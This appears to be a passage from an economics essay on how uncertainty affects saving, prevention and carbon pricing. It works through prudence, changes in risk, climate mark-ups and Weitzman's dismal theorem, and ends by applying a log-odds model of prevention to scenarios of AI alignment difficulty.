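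Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, used the name "prudence" for this motive to prepare for uncertainty, as distinct from a dislike of it. A prudent person has convex marginal utility, meaning that the third derivative of utility is positive. Kimball credits Leland (1968) and Sandmo (1970) with connecting this condition to saving. Jouini, Napp and Nocetti (2013) explain in *Economic Consequences of Nth-Degree Risk Increases and Nth-Degree Risk Attitudes* that when each year's utility depends only on that year's consumption, adding a zero-mean risk to future income raises saving if and only if the marginal utility of future consumption is convex.

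Kimball also measured the strength of the motive by the sure loss of income that would have the same effect on saving as the risk, which he called the precautionary premium. In the example with logarithmic utility, it is 22.5, because a woman who was certain to earn 77.5 next year would also save 11.2. For a small risk, the premium is about half the variance multiplied by −v‴/v″, where v is the utility of future consumption. The amount she would pay to avoid the risk is about half the variance multiplied by −v″/v′. With logarithmic utility, the first ratio is twice the second, so the precautionary premium for a small risk is about twice what she would pay to avoid it.

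### Preventing a share of the loss

Now suppose a planner with wealth w faces a loss θ, and prevention removes a share x of it. Suppose also that its cost doesn't depend on θ or reduce w, as when it takes effort or comes from an earlier budget. The marginal benefit is

θ·u′(w − θ(1 − x)).

Differentiating twice with respect to θ gives

(1 − x)·[−2u″ + θ(1 − x)·u‴].

Risk aversion makes the first term in the brackets positive, and prudence makes the second positive. A planner with both traits therefore has a convex marginal benefit, so a spread in the loss raises prevention. This is the condition we found for the drainage channels, with lost utility in place of damage.

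For example, let w be 20 and utility be logarithmic. When prevention removes half of the loss, the marginal benefit is 0.67 for a sure loss of 10. If the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the marginal benefit is 0.29 for the smaller loss and 1.20 for the larger, which averages 0.74. If preventing a share x of the loss costs (2/3)x² in utility, the best share rises from 0.50 to 0.54. A risk-neutral planner wouldn't respond to this spread, because the marginal benefit would be θ, which still averages 10.

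Prudence matters more when each unit of prevention removes a fixed amount of loss, as the sea wall did. The marginal benefit is then u′(w − θ + x), which, as in the saving problem, is convex only if marginal utility is convex.

The result for a share becomes less certain if prevention takes money from the same wealth that the loss threatens. Let p be the price of removing the whole loss, so that removing a share x costs px. One more unit of x then leaves the planner better off by θ − p, and the second derivative of its value is

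(1 − x)·[−2u″ + (θ − p)(1 − x)·u‴].

Prudence now favours prevention only when the loss is larger than the price of prevention. A prudent planner who faces more risk wants more wealth to cope with it. Prevention leaves the planner richer if the loss turns out to be larger than that price, but poorer if it is smaller.

Buying insurance against part of a loss poses the same problem. Menegatti and Peter (2022), in *Changes in Risky Benefits and in Risky Costs*, distinguish a substitution effect, which leads people to trade risky wealth for certain wealth, from a precautionary effect, which can raise or lower demand for insurance. They show that a wider spread of possible losses raises demand among risk-averse and prudent people whose relative prudence, −c·u‴/u″, is below 2.

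This limit is easiest to interpret when relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. Marginal utility is then c^(−γ), so a 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers it by about γ per cent. Relative prudence equals γ + 1, so it is at most 2 when γ is at most 1, the value for logarithmic utility. A larger γ doesn't necessarily reverse the result. When γ is 3, for example, a spread can lower prevention only if removing the whole loss would cost more than half of the planner's wealth.

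### Choosing how much to rely on a risky technology

A planner may also have to decide how far to rely on a technology that could turn out well or badly, such as advanced AI. Let x now be the amount of exposure and θ the return on each unit, which can be negative. Final wealth is w + xθ, and the marginal value of exposure is θ·u′(w + xθ). Its second derivative in θ is

x·[2u″ + xθ·u‴].

A riskier return would reduce exposure if this expression were always negative. Risk aversion makes the first term negative, but prudence makes the second positive whenever the return is positive. If the second term is large enough, a spread in the return can make a risk-averse planner choose more exposure.

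Suppose γ is 3 and the planner has wealth of 10. There is one chance in 55 of losing the whole stake, and otherwise the planner gains four times the stake. The best stake is 5. Now suppose the chance of loss stays the same, but the gain is equally likely to be two or six times the stake. The average return hasn't changed and the planner is worse off, but the best stake rises to about 5.2.

With a stake of 5, a successful investment now leaves the planner with either 20 or 40, instead of 30. Staking another dollar adds $2 to the 20 or $6 to the 40, but a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone with 20 as to someone with 40. Staking the extra dollar is therefore worth more when the gain is small, and its average value across the two gains is about 16 per cent higher than before. A lower return can also raise the best stake, which would be about 5.6 if a successful investment were certain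 to gain only twice the stake.

With constant relative risk aversion, the second derivative has the same sign as

(γ − 1)·xθ − 2w.

If γ is at most 1, this is negative for every return that leaves the planner with some wealth, so a spread always reduces exposure. If γ is 3, it is positive when the gain xθ is larger than initial wealth. The spread in the example falls entirely among gains of at least that size. If γ is 10, it is positive for gains of more than about 22 per cent of initial wealth, so the paradox doesn't require an extraordinary gain when people are very risk averse.

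Greater uncertainty about how well prevention works can justify buying less of it, even when greater uncertainty about the danger would justify buying more. This is because buying more prevention increases the planner's exposure to uncertainty about whether it works. Suppose a disaster would leave the planner with 10 if nothing were done, utility is logarithmic and the planner has bought one unit of prevention. If each unit will certainly save 2, the marginal benefit of prevention is 0.167. If each unit is equally likely to save nothing or 4, the average marginal benefit is only 0.143. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, describe a related 1991 result by Briys and colleagues. Protection that may not work controls one risk but adds the risk of wasting money, so a more risk-averse person might buy less of it.

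### Risky income and risky savings

The distinction between saving and exposure resolves an old disagreement, which Sandmo (1970) describes in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than one with a safe job. Alfred Marshall thought insecurity had discouraged saving in earlier times, when peasants saw stronger people take what their neighbours had saved.

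Boulding was writing about risky income, and Marshall about risky savings. Saving more doesn't change the size of a risk to income, but if part of the savings might be lost, a person who saves more also has more to lose. Sandmo found that a risk to savings makes people want to save less because saving has become riskier, but also makes them want to save more to protect themselves against very low consumption later.

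If savings are the only source of future consumption, w is zero in the exposure problem. With constant relative risk aversion, a riskier return then lowers saving when γ is below 1, has no effect when γ is 1, and raises saving when γ is above 1. Sandmo derived this threshold by showing that the motive to prepare for the risk outweighs the motive to avoid it only when γ is above 1.

Jouini and colleagues show that the result changes if people also have a safe future income. With enough safe income, the term −2w in the expression above dominates, and a riskier return lowers saving even when γ is well above 1. They prove that for any risk-averse person, there is some level of safe income at which some such increase in risk doesn't raise saving. Prudence therefore can't guarantee more saving when the risk grows with the amount saved.

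Inflation can create such a risk, because it changes what saved money will buy. *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* (Janiak and Rojas King, 2024) shows that prudence isn't enough for uncertain prices to raise saving. Logarithmic utility is again the boundary. A consumer with this utility is prudent, but she spends a constant fraction of her total nominal wealth, so uncertainty about prices doesn't change how much she saves.

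People may also face a risk they can't control alongside one they can. Gollier (2005), in *Optimal portfolio management for individual pension plans*, considers workers with uncertain future wages who choose how much to invest in risky assets. If relative risk aversion is constant and the wage risk is independent of asset returns, the workers save more and put a smaller share of their savings into risky assets. They save more because of prudence, and they choose a smaller risky share because of risk vulnerability, the tendency of an unavoidable risk to make people more averse to other, independent risks. So more uncertainty about one danger can lead people to reduce their exposure to an unrelated technology, even if their beliefs about that technology haven't changed.

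### Restoring a definite answer

*The Effects of Changes in Risk on Risk Taking* (2013), a survey of exposure problems, reviews the two ways to get a definite answer, by restricting people's preferences and by restricting how their beliefs change.

Jouini and colleagues cite Hadar and Seo's 1990 article among the sources for the result that a spread in the return lowers the exposure of every risk averter whose relative prudence is at most 2. If the return instead worsens in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, the condition is that relative risk aversion is at most 1. With constant relative risk aversion, both conditions require γ to be at most 1, which excludes many of the people economists want to study. Gollier's pension simulations, for example, use a γ of 10.

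The alternative is to allow any degree of risk aversion but consider fewer changes in beliefs. In 1985 Meyer and Ormiston defined a strong increase in risk, which moves probability from within the original range of outcomes to outside it, keeping the average the same. Gollier and Schlesinger (2001) explain in *Changes in Risk and Asset Prices* that every risk-averse investor responds to such an increase by demanding less of the asset. The spread in the example with the stake isn't a strong increase, because it replaces a gain of four times the stake with gains of two and six times, and two is inside the original range. The condition would cover a planner who comes to believe that a technology could turn out both better and worse than anything previously thought possible, with the same average return.

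Gollier (1995), in *The Comparative Statics of Changes in Risk Revisited*, found the weakest condition on the change in beliefs that works for every risk averter. When a change meets the condition, the new return is "centrally riskier" than the old one. To check it for an asset with price P, take each payoff t, multiply t − P by its probability, and add up the results from the lowest payoff to a level y. The new return is centrally riskier if there is a number m such that, at every y,

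new total ≤ m × old total.

This works because any risk averter's marginal utility is a weighted sum of cut-off functions, each the marginal utility of someone who values extra money only up to some level of wealth. For such a person, the marginal value of exposure is the running total up to the corresponding payoff. For any risk averter, the marginal value of exposure under the new beliefs is therefore at most m times its value under the old ones. At the old best choice, the marginal value is zero under the old beliefs, so it is zero or negative under the new ones, and more exposure can't be worthwhile.

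Gollier and Schlesinger give the example of an asset that costs 1.1. Its payoff is initially 0 or 3 with equal chances, then changes to 0, 1 or 3 with equal chances. The running totals satisfy the condition with m equal to two thirds.

| Payoffs up to | Old total | New total | Two thirds of old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| 1 | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

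No risk averter who was content with their holding at this price will want more of the asset after the change. But the change lowers the average return and moves probability from the extremes to the middle, so it isn't an increase in risk in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. At prices below 1, the same change no longer meets the condition. Gollier and Schlesinger describe an economy in which the change raises the asset's price from 0.50 to about 0.57.

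The converse also fails, because an increase in risk need not be centrally riskier. In the example with the stake, the running total over outcomes up to a gain of three times the stake rises from −0.02 to 0.96, while the total over all outcomes stays at 3.9. No single m satisfies the condition for both totals. A greater spread in beliefs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for every risk averter to reduce exposure.

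### When only the tail grows

Two beliefs can have the same average and variance while one has a longer tail of severe losses. Suppose the loss under the first belief is 12 with probability three quarters and 4 with probability one quarter. Under the second, it is 8 with probability three quarters and 16 with probability one quarter. Both have an average of 10 and a variance of 12. A planner with quadratic utility is indifferent between them, but a prudent planner prefers the first because its tail of severe losses is shorter.

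The economist Steinar Ekern gave a general definition of such changes in 1980. It uses the cumulative probability functions of the old and new beliefs, F₁ and G₁. Integrating these from the lowest outcome gives F₂ and G₂, integrating again gives F₃ and G₃, and so on. The change from the old beliefs to the new is an Nth-degree increase in risk if G_N is never below F_N, is above it somewhere, and F_k equals G_k at the highest possible outcome for every k from 1 to N. For N = 2, this is Rothschild and Stiglitz's increase in risk, and G₂ − F₂ is the running total T(y). A third-degree increase keeps the mean and variance the same and moves dispersion towards lower outcomes. A fourth-degree increase keeps the mean, variance and third moment the same.

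Jouini and colleagues use a result by Denuit and others to extend the convexity test to all of these changes. If q is the marginal benefit of an action, every Nth-degree increase in the uncertain quantity raises the average of q, or leaves it unchanged, if and only if

(−1)^N · q^(N) ≥ 0,

where q^(N) is the Nth derivative. For N = 2, this says that the marginal benefit is convex. In the saving problem, q is the marginal utility of future consumption, so the response to a longer tail of low incomes depends on the fourth derivative of utility. Logarithmic utility has a negative fourth derivative, and a person with this utility saves more.

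When N is odd, the direction of a change in risk depends on whether the variable is income or a loss. Ekern's third-degree increase in risk lengthens the tail of low values, which is bad for income but good for a loss. Menegatti and Peter show that reversing the scale, so that high values become low ones, reverses the direction of odd-degree changes but not even-degree ones. A longer tail of severe losses is therefore a third-degree decrease in the risk of the loss. It raises the average marginal benefit of prevention if the third derivative of that benefit is positive.

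We can check this with the planner who has wealth of 20 and logarithmic utility. When prevention removes half of the loss, the average marginal benefit is 0.667 for a sure loss of 10, 0.698 under the belief with the shorter bad tail, and 0.708 under the one with the longer tail. Most of the increase here comes from the variance, not the tail. The tail would matter more if the worst loss left the planner close to ruin, where marginal utility rises steeply. The longer tail would not change the marginal benefit of drainage channels with quadratic damage, because that benefit depends only on the average of θ².

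### Why prudent people may spend less on self-protection

So far, we have considered changes in one person's beliefs. If we instead compare people who face the same risk, greater prudence can reduce prevention. Suppose wealth is 20, there is an even chance of losing 10, and spending lowers the probability of the loss but not its size. Economists call this self-protection, while spending that lowers the size of a loss is self-insurance. A risk-neutral person would pay up to about 0.100 to reduce the probability by one percentage point, while someone with logarithmic utility would pay only about 0.092. Courbage and colleagues explain the general result, which Eeckhoudt and Gollier published in 2005. When the probability is around one half, a small reduction barely changes the amount of risk, but the spending leaves less wealth to face that risk, which a prudent person dislikes. Menegatti showed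 in 2009 that timing can reverse the effect. If people pay in an earlier period, when they face no risk, prudence raises self-protection at a probability of one half, because the spending raises expected wealth in the period when the risk arrives. In the example, someone with logarithmic utility who pays out of a sure earlier wealth of 15 would spend up to about 0.104 for the same reduction.

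## How large is the effect in climate economics?

Economists have measured the effect of uncertainty on prevention most often for climate change, where prevention means cutting emissions. The benefit of cutting one more ton of emissions is the social cost of carbon, the expected present value of the damage that ton would cause. If warming were the only market failure, the best tax on a ton would equal this amount.

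### Uncertain warming and total damage

Much of the uncertainty concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere doubles. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) assumed such a doubling and drew 10,000 values of climate sensitivity from a distribution with a long upper tail. They assumed that damage equals the square of warming. When they raised the distribution's standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 °C and kept its average at 3 °C, expected damage rose 60 per cent, from 9.27 to 14.83. They fixed the average because widening a lopsided distribution around its most likely value also raises its average.

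This result concerns the total damage from unabated emissions. The sea wall examples showed that a rise in total damage doesn't determine how much prevention is best, and Lewandowsky and his co-authors left mitigation to a companion article. But we can work out how the benefit of cutting emissions changes in their example. Warming is roughly the climate sensitivity multiplied by a quantity that depends on emissions, so cutting emissions removes a share of the warming, as the drainage channels removed a share of the flood. With quadratic damage, the marginal benefit of a cut is proportional to the average of squared sensitivity, so it also rises by 60 per cent.

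A planner who only wants to keep warming below some limit may respond differently. In the same simulations, the chance of passing 5 °C rose from 0.06 to 14.5 per cent, but the chance of passing 3 °C fell from about 46 to 37 per cent. *Carbon pricing under uncertainty* (van der Ploeg, 2021) finds that a temperature limit requires a lower cap on cumulative emissions when climate sensitivity is more uncertain. This makes sense for a planner who accepts only a small risk of passing the limit, but one who accepts an even chance would base the cap on the median sensitivity. In these simulations the median falls as the spread grows, so that planner would allow more emissions.

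Lewandowsky and colleagues also give the example of raising sea walls to keep the expected number of floods constant. If the sea is certain to rise by 0.5 m, the walls must rise by 0.5 m. If the rise is uncertain, with a mean of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.36 m, the walls must rise by about 1 m. This is because the expected number of floods grows exponentially with the sea's height, so a higher sea than expected adds more floods than an equally lower one prevents.

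Keeping the number of floods constant is a safety target that leaves out the cost of the wall. But if every flood does the same harm and every extra metre of wall costs the same, a planner who minimises expected total cost would also add the extra half metre. Exponential damage has a positive third derivative, which is the condition for a wider spread of possible outcomes to justify a higher sea wall.

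### How much of the carbon price comes from uncertainty?

*The risk-adjusted carbon price* (van den Bremer and van der Ploeg, 2019) splits the carbon price into the price under certainty and mark-ups for four uncertainties. The table shows the results for three assumptions about how fast damage grows with the carbon that people have added to the atmosphere. Prices are in dollars per ton of CO2, and mark-ups are percentages of the price under certainty.

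| | Damage proportional to carbon | Damage grows as carbon to the power 1.28 | Damage grows as carbon to the power 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price under certainty | $25.5 | $26.8 | $77.2 |
| Economic growth | +2% | +1% | −1% |
| Amount of carbon in the air | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Climate sensitivity | +15% | +30% | +61% |
| Damage at a given temperature | +16% | +26% | +15% |
| Price under uncertainty | $34.1 | $41.9 | $140.8 |

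Uncertainty makes up about a quarter of the final price in the first column and 45 per cent in the last. Most of the difference comes from climate sensitivity, which matters more when the damage curve bends upward more sharply.

Uncertainty about the amount of carbon lowers the price in the second and third columns because, although total damage is convex, the damage from one more ton is concave. The same was true of the sea wall when flood damage grew as a power of 1.5.

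The effect is tiny because warming rises less than proportionally with carbon, while damage rises more than proportionally with warming, and the two roughly cancel. Traeger (2015) reached a compatible result with a different model, in which learning how temperature responds to a given amount of CO2 was worth much more than learning where the carbon goes.

These mark-ups don't measure the effect of a mean-preserving spread. The certain case sets each uncertain parameter to its average. Damage depends on high powers of those parameters, so adding uncertainty also raises the average damage at a given temperature and the average climate sensitivity.

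In the first column, damage at a given temperature is proportional to a parameter raised to the power 3.7. Uncertainty about the parameter raises the average of this quantity by about 15 per cent. The damage from one more ton is proportional to the same quantity, so uncertainty that left its average unchanged would not affect the price. The whole mark-up for damage at a given temperature therefore comes from the higher average of this quantity.

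The case without uncertainty implies a climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C, while the average under uncertainty is 2.8 °C. When damage is proportional to carbon, the full long-run uncertainty raises the price by about 24 per cent under the model's formula. The higher average alone would raise the price by about 14 per cent, and the spread around that average adds about 9 per cent more. The mark-up in the table is only 15 per cent because the full uncertainty takes decades to develop. If both averages had stayed fixed, total uncertainty would have raised the price in the first column by well under half of the 34 per cent that the table implies.

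### Uncertain growth can raise or lower the price

The table assumes that economic growth varies from year to year about as much as world GDP has, with a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent. If it varied as much as returns on financial assets, at 12 per cent, uncertainty about growth would matter more than uncertainty about the climate. It works through the discount rate. After allowing for the growth of damages, the rate in the model is

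r = ρ + (η − 1)(g − ½γσ²).

Here ρ is impatience, g is average growth, σ is the standard deviation of growth and γ is relative risk aversion. The parameter η measures aversion to inequality between generations, and a higher η gives less weight to benefits for richer generations. Raising σ spreads out the possible levels of future GDP without changing the expected level.

The spread has two opposing effects on the price. Prudence makes the planner care more about the future, which raises the price. But damages in the model are a fraction of GDP, so cutting emissions saves the most money when people are rich and need it least. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg call this the insurance effect, and it lowers the price. The net effect is to raise the price if η is above 1 and lower it if η is below 1.

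We can calculate the size of both from their values of 1.5 per cent for ρ, 2 per cent for g, 4.3 for γ and 12 per cent for σ. In the simplest version of the model, the price is inversely proportional to the sum of r and the rate at which carbon leaves the atmosphere, which is 0.35 per cent a year.

- If η is 1.5, uncertainty lowers r from 2.5 to about 0.95 per cent, and the price more than doubles.
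- If η is two thirds, uncertainty raises r from 0.83 to about 1.87 per cent, and the price falls by nearly half.

In the revised version of *The risk-adjusted carbon price*, van den Bremer and van der Ploeg (2021) note that asset-pricing theories usually assume an η below 1, but they use 1.5 in their own estimates.

An article from the Cato Institute makes a related case for a lower carbon price. If growth is slow, emissions and climate damage will probably be smaller, so climate damage tends to narrow the range of possible future incomes. Adding a risk premium would then lower the carbon price below the level that expected damages alone would justify. This argument holds only if climate damage is small compared with the uncertainty about growth.

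With η at 1.5 and full allowance for delayed warming, van den Bremer and van der Ploeg find a carbon price of $11.5 under certainty and $39.8 when the model uses the volatility of asset returns. Of the added $28.3, uncertain growth contributes $18.7, climate sensitivity $4.7 and damage at a given temperature $4.9. The price is only $14.6 when the model uses the volatility of GDP. Raising risk aversion, γ, from 4.3 to 6 increases the price from $39.8 to $92.2 with asset-return volatility but leaves it at $14.6 with GDP volatility. They consider the model's main drawback to be that it must use the same volatility for both, although asset returns vary far more than GDP. Much of the apparent effect of risk aversion therefore depends on which volatility is used, a choice that has little to do with the climate.

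The price also depends on whether unexpected warming coincides with low or high economic growth. In the case where the price under uncertainty was $34.1, it rises to $40.1 if unexpected warming always coincides with low growth, and falls to $28.1 if it always coincides with high growth. The price is higher with low growth because cutting emissions is a better hedge when it prevents the most damage in poor futures. A volcanic eruption could link temperature and growth, since it cools the planet and harms the economy.

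*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) adds random growth and tipping points, such as the irreversible melting of an ice sheet, to DICE. With random growth, they found prices for 2005 of $59 to $99 per ton of carbon across plausible preferences, or about $16 to $27 per ton of CO2. Damage from tipping points should be discounted at a much lower rate than damage from ordinary warming, because a permanent loss is only weakly related to short-run swings in the economy and so the insurance effect is weak.

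In many of the cases studied, uncertainty about growth left the average path of the carbon price close to the path under certainty, but made the price at a given date very hard to predict. The median price for 2100 was $286 per ton of carbon, with a one-in-ten chance of more than $700.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All of these prices are finite, but in 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman described a limiting case in which they would not be. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* summarises his "dismal theorem" as showing that the risk premium could be infinite when uncertainty is unbounded.

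For example, suppose future consumption is a fraction C of today's and relative risk aversion is 2, so that one more sure unit of future consumption is worth 1/C². A planner who is certain that C will be 0.5 values that unit at 4. Another planner thinks every value of C between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average is still 0.5, but the expected value of 1/C² is infinite, because as C approaches zero, marginal utility rises faster than the probability of such small values falls. The second planner would give up almost anything today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future.

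More generally, suppose the probability that consumption will be below c is c^a. The value of a sure unit is then a/(a − γ) if a is greater than γ, and infinite otherwise. For example, it is 3 when γ is 2 and a is 3. The theorem therefore holds only if marginal utility rises without limit and the tail is fat enough relative to the planner's risk aversion.

Weitzman obtained his fat tail by assuming that the planner must estimate how variable growth is from limited data. This uncertainty makes the probability of consumption below c shrink more slowly than c^a as c approaches zero, for any positive a, so the value is infinite at every positive level of risk aversion.

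If consumption can't fall below some floor, the value of a sure unit is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the floor chosen, and nobody has good evidence for where the floor should be. In the example with equally likely values, the value is 199 if the floor is 1 per cent of today's consumption and 1,999 if it is 0.1 per cent. A limit on how bad any outcome can be for utility also limits the effect, because a tail event can then lower expected utility by no more than its probability times the largest possible loss.

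William Nordhaus, who created DICE, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, because it needs both very fat tails and strong aversion to risk. Robert Pindyck argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. He pointed out that once marginal utility has a limit, a belief with a thin tail can justify more prevention than one with a fat tail. In our example with a floor of 10 per cent, the planner who considers all values equally likely puts the value of a sure unit at 19. A planner certain that consumption will be 20 per cent of today's level has a belief with no tail and puts that value at 25.

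These replies show that willingness to pay need not be unbounded, but a finite value can still be very large, so the tail may still be important. Cai and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that arguments based on tail probabilities are less convincing because those probabilities are so hard to estimate.

The theorem also concerns the value of a sure unit of consumption, which prevention may not provide. Suppose relative risk aversion is 1.5 and every value of C is again equally likely. A sure unit is still worth an infinite amount. But a policy that raises consumption by the same small percentage in every case adds very little when consumption is close to zero, so its value is finite. Even an extremely fat tail therefore doesn't justify unlimited spending on prevention that achieves almost nothing in the worst cases.

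### What carries over to other catastrophes

For any danger, an analyst can ask what shape the marginal benefit curve for prevention has, whether prevention avoids more harm in rich futures or poor ones, and whether the added uncertainty has also raised the average harm.

The percentages are harder to apply to other catastrophes, because climate economists have data to work from. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg used the distributions for climate sensitivity in the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and a survey of published damage estimates. Even so, changing the damage function raised the total mark-up from 34 to 82 per cent. For a catastrophe with no record of smaller losses, an analyst would have less evidence about the damage function and could defend a wider range of mark-ups.

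Their method also assumes that damage is less than about 10 per cent of GDP. Losses of that size barely change the value of an extra dollar, so the model can leave out the effect of climate damage on marginal utility. With relative risk aversion of 4.3, losing 5 per cent of consumption raises marginal utility by about 25 per cent, while losing half of it raises it almost twentyfold. For a catastrophe on that scale, the omitted effect could be larger than all the mark-ups in the model.

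The mark-ups also assume that nobody learns more about the climate. Jensen and Traeger show in *Pricing Climate Risk* that the premium for risk is smaller if future policymakers can respond to what they observe. (This is Svenn Jensen, not the Martin Jensen who studied policy functions.) Policymakers have time to respond to a slow danger such as warming, but they might not in a sudden catastrophe.

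## Does uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe matter in itself?

For a catastrophe such as human extinction, the size of the loss is largely fixed, and most of the uncertainty concerns its probability, p. Suppose one planner is sure that p is 10 per cent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent. If prevention removes the same share of p in either case, the two planners should take the same amount of precaution.

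Let x be the share of p that prevention removes, c its cost, w the planner's wealth and L the loss. For a known p, expected utility is

u(w − c) − p(1 − x)·[u(w − c) − u(w − c − L)].

For any x, this is linear in p, so averaging it over the planner's beliefs only replaces p with its mean. Both planners have a mean of 10 per cent, so they have the same expected utility at every level of prevention and the same best choice. For example, removing half of the danger lowers the sure planner's probability of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent. For the unsure planner, it lowers the probability from 20 to 10 per cent half of the time and does nothing otherwise, so the average reduction is also 5 points.

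Risk aversion and prudence don't change this result, because they affect the size of the bracket but the bracket is the same for both planners. In the sea wall example, uncertainty left the best choice unchanged but made the planner worse off. Here it neither changes the best choice nor makes the planner worse off. Courbage and colleagues show that only the average probability matters for prevention that reduces the size of the loss, too, as long as the planner doesn't dislike unknown probabilities in themselves.

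### Two-stage lotteries

The unsure planner in effect faces a two-stage lottery. A coin flip settles whether p is 0 or 20 per cent, and a second draw settles whether the catastrophe happens. The overall chance of catastrophe is the average of 0 and 20 per cent, which is 10 per cent. Under an assumption economists call the reduction of compound lotteries, people care only about the overall chances, not the stages that produce them.

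Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, notes evidence that people don't always obey this assumption, though they do seem to satisfy another, compound independence, under which replacing a second-stage lottery with a better one improves the whole. Together with continuity (tiny changes in probability don't cause jumps in preference), the two assumptions imply expected utility. Either assumption alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. Someone who wants to treat the two planners differently, even though prevention works equally well for both, must therefore give up part of the standard theory.

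Some theorists have objected that nobody can be uncertain about a probability, because a probability already expresses a person's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty about probability*, Mosleh and Bier (1996) answer by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. A planner may not know a fact on which the probability depends, such as whether a dam has a hidden crack that raises its chance of failing from zero to 20 per cent. This uncertainty fits the standard theory. She may also be unable to say whether her own degree of belief is 10 or 12 per cent, and this imprecision doesn't appear to fit the usual axioms.

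Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, defines the unknown p as the number you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. He shows that the probability to use for a single event is the mean of your beliefs about p, rather than the median, which others had suggested. For example, if there is a 60 per cent chance that p is 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is 20.6 per cent.

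Official guidance often tells risk analysts to report how unsure they are about their probabilities. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that this often does not improve decisions, and that it has no value when the final action must rest on the information available now. According to Mosleh and Bier, this uncertainty can matter only when the expected value of whatever the planner cares about is not linear in the probability. This can happen because of the way prevention works, because the danger persists, or because the probability is related to some other unknown.

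### Prevention that works best when the outcome is in doubt

Suppose a safeguard blocks one route to catastrophe and can remove at most 5 percentage points of risk. It cuts the sure planner's risk from 10 to 5 per cent. For the unsure planner, it removes 5 points if p is 20 per cent and nothing if p is 0, an average of 2.5. The safeguard is worth half as much to the unsure planner because its benefit is capped, as the benefit of relocation was in the flood examples.

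Prevention may also have little effect on the probability of catastrophe, p, when p is close to 0 or 1. A convenient way to represent this is to suppose that each unit of prevention lowers the log-odds of catastrophe, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 1, which divides the odds by about 2.7. This would happen if catastrophe struck whenever the difficulty of avoiding it exceeded the effort made plus an element of luck, and luck followed a bell-shaped logistic distribution. If the difficulty is far above or far below the effort, another unit of effort rarely changes the outcome.

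If z is the log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). One more unit of prevention therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe at the rate

p(1 − p).

This function is concave in p, so for a given mean, uncertainty about p lowers its average value. The table gives our own calculations for three beliefs about p, each with a mean of 10 per cent.

| Belief about p | Average marginal effect |
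|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 0.09 |
| Even odds of 0 and 20% | 0.08 |
| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 100% | 0 |

The average marginal effect equals the mean of p times one minus that mean, less the variance of p. Variance therefore gives the exact size of the reduction here, although it is a poor measure of uncertainty in general. In the last row, catastrophe is either impossible or certain. The planner expects as much harm as in the other two rows, but no amount of this kind of prevention would reduce it.

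People who work on AI have described something close to this last belief. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios for how hard it could be:

- In optimistic scenarios, techniques that developers already had in 2023 are largely sufficient, and there is very little chance of catastrophe from a failure of safety.
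- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects safety research to have the most effect in intermediate scenarios and little effect on the risk in pessimistic ones. It also warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

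Suppose, for illustration, that p in these scenarios is 1, 50 or 99 per cent, with equal chances, so the mean is 50 per cent. A planner sure that p is 50 per cent would estimate the marginal effect of safety research at 0.25, while one who gives the three scenarios equal weight would estimate it at 0.09. About 93 per cent of that 0.09 comes from the 50 per cent scenario.

A complete halt to development works differently because it would remove all of the danger from new systems, even in the pessimistic scenario. Its benefit equals p, so it is linear in p. For the planner who thinks the world is either certainly safe or certainly doomed, a halt removes 10 points of risk on average, just as it would for someone sure that the risk is 10 per cent. A wider spread can therefore strengthen the case for halting rather than doing more research, but it does not change the case for halting rather than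 doing nothing.

Later statements by people at Anthropic have put less weight on the possibility that alignment is unsolvable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for the company's staff, uses the researcher Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through the invention of the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in mathematics. The essay describes most current models as fairly well aligned, but says there is little evidence so far to rule out a problem as hard as Apollo. It is more sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

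If they are right, the average danger is lower and safety research is more useful. In our example, suppose the planner moves all the probability on the pessimistic scenario to the intermediate one. The average p falls from 50 to about 34 per cent, but the marginal effect of research rises from 0.09 to 0.17. Evidence that a problem is easier to solve can therefore be a reason to spend more on solving it.

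### What a single estimate of effectiveness leaves open

All of this depends on whether the log-odds formula describes prevention better than the assumption that prevention removes a fixed share of p, and we can rarely tell from people's estimates. For example, in *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant guessed that a well-executed one-year pause for safety work would cut the risk from around 40 to 20 per cent, compared with a token effort, but stressed very low confidence in these numbers.

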